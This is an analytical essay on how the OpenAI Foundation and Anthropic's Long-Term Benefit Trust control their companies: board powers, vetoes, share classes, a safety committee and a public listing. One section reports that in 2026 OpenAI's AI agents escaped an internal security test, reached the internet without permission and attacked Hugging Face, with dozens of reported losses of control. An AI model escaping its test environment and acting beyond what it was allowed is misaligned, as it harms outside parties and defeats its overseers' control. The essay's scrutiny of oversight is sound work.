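Records from that weekend could help settle the matter. If most employees decided to leave only after Microsoft offered them jobs, the offers mattered more than the board's poor explanation. If they had already decided on Friday night, the explanation probably mattered more. Comparing employees with and without shares to sell would be less useful, since nearly everyone signed the letter. Messages inside Microsoft might show whether Nadella would have accepted a different chief executive if the board had consulted him first.

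The most convincing evidence would be a case in which another developer still needed investors' money and its controlling body prepared carefully before dismissing a successful chief executive. If staff and investors still forced his return, the structure would be to blame. Novo Nordisk does not provide that test because its foundation had both a prepared plan and a much stronger position.

For now, it seems that poor execution probably decided the outcome at OpenAI because the structure left the directors almost no room for mistakes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, won easily even though it lost a candidate just before the vote and annoyed the world's largest sovereign wealth fund.

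### Refusing one decision instead of dismissing a leader

Appointing and dismissing the chief executive is a normal duty of a nonprofit board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. But dismissal puts the company's whole leadership in question, even if the board's complaint is narrow, and gives everyone who depends on the chief executive a reason to resist at the same time. The board also needs someone else to run the company immediately.

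Blocking a decision requires much less of a board than firing a chief executive. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and wrongly told others that it needed none. Schizer said that if this was true, no board should accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. If OpenAI's board had held a veto over releases, it could have held back GPT-4 Turbo until someone reviewed it. Altman would have kept his job, employees could still have sold their shares, and few of them would have moved to Microsoft over a delay of some weeks. The directors would have had to prove only that a review was missing, not that Altman had a pattern of dishonesty. ICANN similarly blocked the .org sale without removing anyone.

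A veto also has weaknesses. Directors can refuse only what they know about, and Zilis's account of ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's board did not always know. Some refusals would provoke as much resistance as a dismissal. If the board had turned down the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023, OpenAI might have run short of computing power, and its researchers would have had good reason to look for work elsewhere. A chief executive who expects many refusals may threaten to resign, which would set off the same contest as a dismissal.

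A controlling body still needs the power to dismiss a chief executive, who could otherwise ignore its refusal to approve a model. But the refusal would make a later dismissal easier to defend. If OpenAI's directors had refused to approve a model and then dismissed Altman for releasing it anyway, they could have told the staff exactly what he had done.

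## OpenAI since 2025: what the foundation controls and how it has used it

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can now stop the release of a model without dismissing anyone, a power that might have served the nonprofit better in 2023 than dismissing the chief executive. The nonprofit came close to losing nearly all its power over the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

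The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The day before, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI, agreeing not to object in return for a list of commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

### Shares that choose the directors

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company's equity at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation was the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, with $167 billion.

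The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors and let it remove them at any time. Its control would be much weaker if it had only a 26% stake.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former employee who opposed the restructuring. If every share votes and each carries one vote, about 90% of the shares outside the foundation would have to favor removal. That would fall to about 78% if new share issues cut the foundation's stake to 15%. Investors can remove no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months, and the foundation would choose the replacements. Investors therefore can't put their own people on the board, but a director who wants to stay has some reason not to antagonize them.

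The company also needs the foundation's written consent to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states its mission;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote in elections of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

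Most of these vetoes protect the foundation's position. They don't cover the choice of chief executive, the annual budget or the start of a training run, so on those matters the foundation depends on the directors it appointed.

The foundation can also give up its control, because the California agreement lets its board decide whether to part with the Class N shares. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. During that time, the state can study the proposed change at the foundation's expense and ask a court to stop it. Unlike ICANN in the .org sale, California has no right to refuse consent.

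### A rule against weighing profit

The directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' interests against other interests. OpenAI's certificate makes an exception for safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

Suppose two more months of testing would cost the company $500 million in sales. A director of an ordinary PBC could weigh shareholders' loss against the risk of releasing the model now. An OpenAI director has to ignore shareholders' loss, but she may still consider what the money would have done for the mission, such as paying for safety research. She may also worry that a less careful rival will take the lead, or even believe that early release is safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges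 it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing for a future with "broadly distributed" power so that more people can help society adapt.

These are all arguments about the mission, and each can support the decision that shareholders want. The rule excludes profit as a reason for a risky release, but a court would have trouble telling whether a director who cited the mission was really thinking about profit.

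The rule also depends on which decisions count as matters of safety and security, and OpenAI has not published a definition. Releasing a powerful new model surely counts, but lobbying against a safety law or signing a military contract might not. If the company treats such a decision as commercial, its directors can again weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission.

### The committee that can halt a release

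The board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four members, including Altman, and the committee could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September the board made it an independent oversight body without Altman. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

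The 2025 agreements kept OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the foundation instead of moving it to the company. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security. Kolter is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get. Outsiders can't check the exact extent of these powers, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

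### What the nonprofit gave up

The foundation kept more than OpenAI first offered it and less than it had before.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to investors | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | A stake of about 2%, by press reports, and all profits above the caps | 26% at closing and a warrant for more shares |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of the company's management | Appointment of directors, six vetoes and the safety committee |
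| Priority of the mission | Over profit in all decisions | Over profit in safety and security decisions |
| AGI | For the nonprofit to govern, and outside Microsoft's license | Within Microsoft's license |

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft will have access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided that AGI was too dangerous to sell, and Microsoft would have had no claim to it. The foundation can still use its committee to try to stop a release, but it no longer has a general right to decide what happens to AGI.

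OpenAI said it dropped the profit caps because it wanted a structure that would help it raise capital and keep talented staff. It also argued that caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

Whether the foundation got a fair price depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small earlier stake and the new warrant, the two arrangements compare as follows:

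| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the foundation if OpenAI is very successful, but much worse if it becomes the most valuable company in history, the outcome the caps were designed for. The real break-even point is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired her own adviser, the investment bank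 Moelis, before deciding not to object.

The warrant makes up some of the difference. It gives the foundation additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing, so if it issued no new shares, the foundation would start to benefit from the warrant at a company value of around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might be better off with caution. The objection is sound, though the foundation's 26% stake already gives it a similar reason.

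### Two formal delays

The best available evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a September review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements and called the testimony encouraging.

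The delays count against the idea that the committee approves whatever it receives. The informal delays may be more informative than the two formal ones, because they suggest that the committee asks questions before it decides. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter did not give the reasons for the delays, their length or their cost, and some may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay that hurt the company.

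### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A majority of the foundation's board is six, so if the other two directors wanted to replace the company's board, they would need the support of four directors who sit on it.

OpenAI says its foundation and company share directors to avoid fragmented governance and to ensure that the mission and commercial success "advance together". Sharing directors does help the foundation, because directors who sit on the company's board learn about problems that a separate foundation might not hear about for months. But OpenAI's boards overlap far more than those of the most profitable Danish foundation-owned companies. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each, which might help them recognize a conflict but doesn't remove it.

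Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant customers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, notes that the chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Nav Canada would not allow the head of a significant customer on its board. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who is independent.

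### No known oversight staff

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. As of September, the foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that did AI research and ensured safety.

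The foundation could get oversight staff. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. The foundation also has money to spend, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. If it still has no oversight staff, its board has either chosen not to ask for them or not thought them necessary. The committee may get help from the company's own safety teams, but it would then rely on the people it oversees for information about their work.

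### A critic's audit of the agreements

Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments in the agreements. Critics of the restructuring wrote it, and they had access only to public information.

| Assessment in September 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation holds the Class N shares; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation's consent to major changes; meetings with the attorneys general |
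| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the foundation; independent majority |
| To be determined | 2 | Second foundation-only director; annual public report |

Even these critics did not identify a proven breach, which is to OpenAI's credit. But eight of the 20 ratings are presumptions, made mostly because nothing public suggests a breach. The three doubtful commitments are also among the most important, because they concern whether the foundation's directors have the freedom and means to put the mission first. OpenAI takes a much more favorable view and claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the restructuring preserved the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

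OpenAI has since met one of the two outstanding commitments. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the same problem, and he advises the US government's center for AI standards. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment probably matters more than the change in the number of directors, because it gives the committee a second technical expert, one who takes catastrophic risk seriously.

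The appointment added a director seven weeks before the deadline, but nine people still sat on both boards. OpenAI had earlier said that a second foundation director would "transition" to serving only the foundation, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board.

The other commitment was to publish a report, at least once a year, on the company's progress toward its mission. The first anniversary passed in late October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. Such a report could answer many of the questions above, including how many people work for the committee.

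### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident tested the foundation's oversight because OpenAI's staff had made several safety decisions in the preceding weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's earlier statements and the critics' September review.

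| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Publicly known role of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet | None |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that they did not need to stop it | None |
| July 4–8 | Agents caused an outage; staff made repairs and resumed testing | None |
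| July 19–20 | Staff detected further activity and traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's models | None |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | Overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings |

The committee was therefore involved by July 21. In its statement that day, OpenAI (2026) did not say when the committee first learned of the problem, and the longer August account does not mention the committee. In a September letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI when the committee first learned of the problem and what role it had played (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

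The committee probably did not know about the early warnings. OpenAI admits that even the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize what the other team had seen in May, so the information is unlikely to have reached a group of part-time directors. It would be worse for the committee if its members had known and let the testing continue.

The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have helped. It gives the committee an occasion to ask questions when OpenAI wants to release a model, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have come before the committee. A foundation that could veto only releases might not learn of a dangerous internal model until it had caused harm.

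The committee's formal authority is wide enough to cover this, since it includes oversight of how OpenAI develops models. But OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule requiring staff to tell the committee about certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025, so the policy did not reflect the new structure or the committee's power to require safeguards. In August OpenAI promised to update it.

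OpenAI slowed down after the attack. It paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a training run or approve its restart. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If the committee ordered either pause, that would be the best evidence so far that the foundation can restrain the company when doing so hurts its competitive position. If managers made the decision themselves, they deserve credit, but it would be little evidence of what the foundation could do with less willing managers.

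### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and on November 16, 2026, sued both the foundation and the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. He says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

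OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The reported claims do not include a breach of the 2025 agreement, although the agreement leaves the state free to bring other cases. Bonta may have had practical reasons to leave a breach claim out. To prove that directors broke the mission-only rule, he would have to show what they considered, or that nobody asked them. The unfair competition claim depends more on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. Unfair competition law also provides for financial penalties, which the agreement does not.

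Bonta could have brought the same two claims against a developer with no foundation, so the most forceful public response to the attack apparently does not rely on the special duties that OpenAI accepted in 2025. He is also seeking penalties from a charity whose assets his office is supposed to protect.

The penalties may be small. He wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once. The court could count many more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The orders he seeks could matter more than the money. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that one would require OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. A judge would then supervise work that the foundation's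 committee already has the authority to oversee.

### What a share listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 and is expected to list in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked Bonta in May to reconsider the 2025 agreement before any listing and to examine whether the foundation was independent enough.

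The foundation's Class N rights should survive a public listing, since nothing in the California agreement ends them at that point. They last as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, and the company can't weaken them without the foundation's consent. But the foundation could agree to weaker rights if OpenAI's bankers said that investors would then pay more for the shares, and most of the people making that decision also sit on the board of the company that wants to list. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the listing terms. Selling new shares would also dilute the foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

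The safety committee's right of approval is less secure, because it rests on a contract between two organizations that have nearly the same directors and could agree to change it. The foundation would have to notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require his permission.

A listing would also make delays more expensive. In early December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue was now the company's most important business measure, though he urged them to resist pressures that got in the way of the mission. Mint reported that annualized revenue had been roughly flat since September, about 20% below the company's internal goal. Kolter's committee met no resistance when it asked for its first two delays, but it might meet some if it held back a major model just before a listing, with revenue already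 below target.

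## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's founders chose to share control of their company, whereas OpenAI's foundation controls OpenAI largely because it began as a charity and two attorneys general insisted that the charity stay in charge. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 they gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, they also gave themselves a majority of the votes on most other matters. The trust still picks four of the seven directors, but for one of them it needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

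### What the trustees are supposed to do

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove directors but pays no dividends and would earn nothing if someone bought the company. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first five. The trustees own no Anthropic stock. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Anthropic gives the trust a modest amount of money for its expenses.

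A trustee gains nothing if Anthropic's share price doubles, while OpenAI's foundation would gain a great deal from a similar rise at OpenAI. But the trust has no wealth of its own to pay for researchers or lawyers. A trustee who annoys her colleagues can also lose her seat within a year, as Mehli Mistry lost his at the Tata Trusts when his term came up for renewal.

Like Anthropic's directors, the trustees must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees never have to ignore investors' interests and could always put them first. Anthropic's directors, and the trustees who elect most of them, may consider shareholders' losses when they decide a question of safety, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard those losses entirely.

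### Slow to fill its seats

The trust gained its power in stages tied to dates and to how much money Anthropic had raised. At first it could elect one of five directors. Fried and Reiter report that it would gain a second seat by May 2026 and a third by May 2027, or sooner if the company raised $5 billion and then $6 billion. The company raised the money early, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of its charter, predicted that the trust would have two seats in July 2024 and three, a majority, in November.

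The trust took longer to use this right. One of its appointees, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. In May 2025, six months after it was due to gain its majority, the trust appointed Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By April 2026 the board had grown to seven, with four seats for the trust. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, held one of those four.

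It is less clear who held the fourth. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the trust's choice. They list Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as elected by ordinary shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), says the trust elected Liddell and the shareholders elected Amodei, but loops inferred this by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, the four directors the trust elected to oversee Anthropic's managers included one of those managers.

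Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and according to loops, the chief executive could break a tie. For more than four months before Anthropic filed for its listing, the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors even if they had all agreed, though the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

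The charter did prevent Anthropic from ending the trust's majority by adding other directors. The company could not change the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless it was adding seats and let the trust elect at least half of them. But the rule did not require the trust to appoint anyone.

### Who the trustees are and what they know

The trustees have changed almost completely since 2023.

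| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah, Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson |
| January 2026 | Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar |
| July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Ben Bernanke |
| October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs |

Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. When Bernanke joined, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Anthropic still planned to name a fifth trustee. Cuéllar then left, and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

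Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Christiano, who did, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, but they still have to understand some of what a director is looking at to know whether the director is overseeing safety well. Spanish savings banks whose chairmen lacked banking experience tended to have more bad loans, even though chairmen did not approve each loan themselves. A defender could fairly reply that judgment about people matters more than technical skill in choosing directors. Bernanke has run a powerful institution in a crisis, and Stubbs has advised the US government on defense technology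 and written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI.

Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but the board makes the final decision. It has also sent them its reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

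Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust also had to receive notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of its shares changed hands. Fried and Reiter give the notice period for certain major transactions as five days. To stop a deal in that time, four busy trustees would have to study it, decide it was wrong, and either persuade the directors to block it or find new directors who would. Anthropic's trustees can only advise or replace directors, whereas OpenAI's foundation can refuse consent to a sale and its safety committee can halt a release.

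None of these arrangements clearly covers an accident during internal testing, such as the one that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. As of early 2026, no trustee sat on Anthropic's board. This means trustees do not have to judge decisions they made as directors, but the Danish evidence suggests that having no overlap may be a disadvantage.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic filed its plan for a public listing on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of share.

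| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Most matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally nothing |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | Most matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
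| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial claim. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, so a business partner's stake can gain votes through a sale.

Within the founders' company, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of them can usually decide how to vote the share, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei therefore can't use it alone. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews.

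Fewer people are needed to control half the votes as founders leave. If three remain, two can decide. The arrangement ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, but the company then waits another 450 days before taking back the share without payment. Class F could therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves. It can also end in other ways, such as the founders dissolving their company.

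The trust keeps its appointment rights after Class F ends, and ordinary investors then elect the other directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with each group's three-year terms ending in a different year. This would make it hard for investors to replace their directors quickly. American companies once widely used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since dropped them.

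### When the trust has four votes

The listing changed the rules for one of the trust's four seats. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three directors on its own and that shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the shareholders' votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust, and has used it to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee.

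Suppose the trust wants the board to dismiss the chief executive or delay a model, but only the three directors it elected vote in favor and the three elected by shareholders vote against.

| Seventh director | Votes for | Votes against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | The trust gets its way |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The proposal fails |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | A tie |

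Before the listing, the trust could have replaced directors who disagreed with it until it had four votes. Now it can count on three, and it has a fourth only if the seventh director, whom the committee accepted, shares its view on the question. If that director later changes sides, the trust needs the committee's permission to remove them.

The same rule prevents the founders from putting an ally in the seat unless the trust nominates one, so a director acceptable to both sides might be hard for either to pressure. But the committee can refuse every nominee and leave the seat empty. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the final charter kept this tie-breaking rule, an empty seat would suit the founders better than an independent director.

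Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the study of Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, said that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times, 2026). That may be too mild, because the trust's only real power is to form a majority on the board, and going from four certain votes to three removes most of that power.

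The trust's earlier majority also had limits. As of early 2026, the charter allowed Anthropic to require approval for certain matters from either one investor-elected director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's four appointees made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they would have needed a fifth vote. The list of matters was in an unpublished agreement with investors, and loops found that the September charter no longer contained the rule. The trust's directors may therefore have become freer to act as a majority, even as it became less certain over the same few months that they would be one.

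### Who can remove the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on a change until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" and wrote that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful, but they gave no figure for it.

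*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The missing threshold matters because a handful of large investors might reach 60%, while 95% would give almost any sizeable group of shareholders a veto.

The 2024 analysis of the charter found that changes to the trust's special share rights had to meet a voting threshold and also needed approval from 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three appointees. These requirements protected only the rights written into the charter. Loops found no rule in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Shareholders who wanted to remove the trustees would naturally use whichever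 document was easier to change.

Later reports put the required majority at 85%. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing, concluded instead that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They might do so through the employees' Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, but this is an inference from the purpose of those shares.

The exact rule that has applied since the listing determines who has power over the trust, but none of these accounts establishes it. They leave unclear how large the majority must be, which shares count toward it, and whether employees' votes can replace investors'.

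| Possible rule | Who could remove the trust |
|---|---|
| 85% of general votes, including Class F | The founders, with about 70% of Class A votes |
| 85% of Class A votes alone | Investors, unless holders of more than 15% object |
| Founders and employees together | The company's own leaders and staff, without outside investors |

If Class F counts toward an 85% threshold, the founders can block any attempt by everyone else to remove the trust, because the others have at most 49.9% of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Class A holdings for the seven founders that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. That is roughly a tenth of the company, so if Class F doesn't count, they would need allies with perhaps another 5% to block a removal.

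Mowshowitz's reading is the most troubling for anyone who hopes the trust will restrain management, because on this reading managers could remove the trust with their colleagues' support. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff might behave differently. Some have called on the company to train new models more slowly, and if employees trusted the trustees more than their managers, their vote would protect the trust.

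### Whether the trustees have too little power or too much

Critics usually fear that a body like the trust will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter also worry that it will defy them. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating board of independent directors with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever, so the directors hurt investors and brought about the sales they were trying to prevent.

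Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. They think the shareholders' power to remove Anthropic's trustees makes a repeat much less likely, but accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They think investors probably wouldn't use this power if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public anger, and would save it for trustees who behaved unreasonably.

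That distinction would be hard to draw at the time. If trustees wanted to stop a model because of a risk that only some experts believed in, investors who stood to lose billions could easily call them unreasonable. The sample is also tiny, since Fried and Reiter place only three companies, including Anthropic, in this category. They admit they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public breakdown. It may not have had a serious dispute yet.

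When OpenAI's crisis broke out, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The company has since shown that investors will accept very little control. It warned them in its prospectus that its mission might lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. They still bought about $81 billion of stock at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic first announced, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

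This is good evidence that such a structure need not stop a successful developer from raising money, but weaker evidence that investors expect the structure to cost them anything. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic who took many calls from investment managers before the listing, said that few of them asked about governance. Perhaps they were content to let the company put safety first, as Underwood believes it will, or assumed it would rarely have to choose between safety and profit.

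The trust's own record gives them little basis for deciding which. No public disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's managers is known, and nobody has described anything like the two delays that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee reported under oath. The trustees see reports on new models before release, so they may have changed plans quietly. They may also have had nothing to object to, or known too little to object.

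The trust's lawyers gave another reason for patience in 2023, when they called it "a kind of modest experiment". Trustees who gained power gradually could learn to use it before the stakes became very high. That argument was sensible for the first few years, but it is harder to make now. The trust was meant to become more secure as the technology grew more powerful, but in 2026 Anthropic made one of the trust's four seats depend on a committee's consent.

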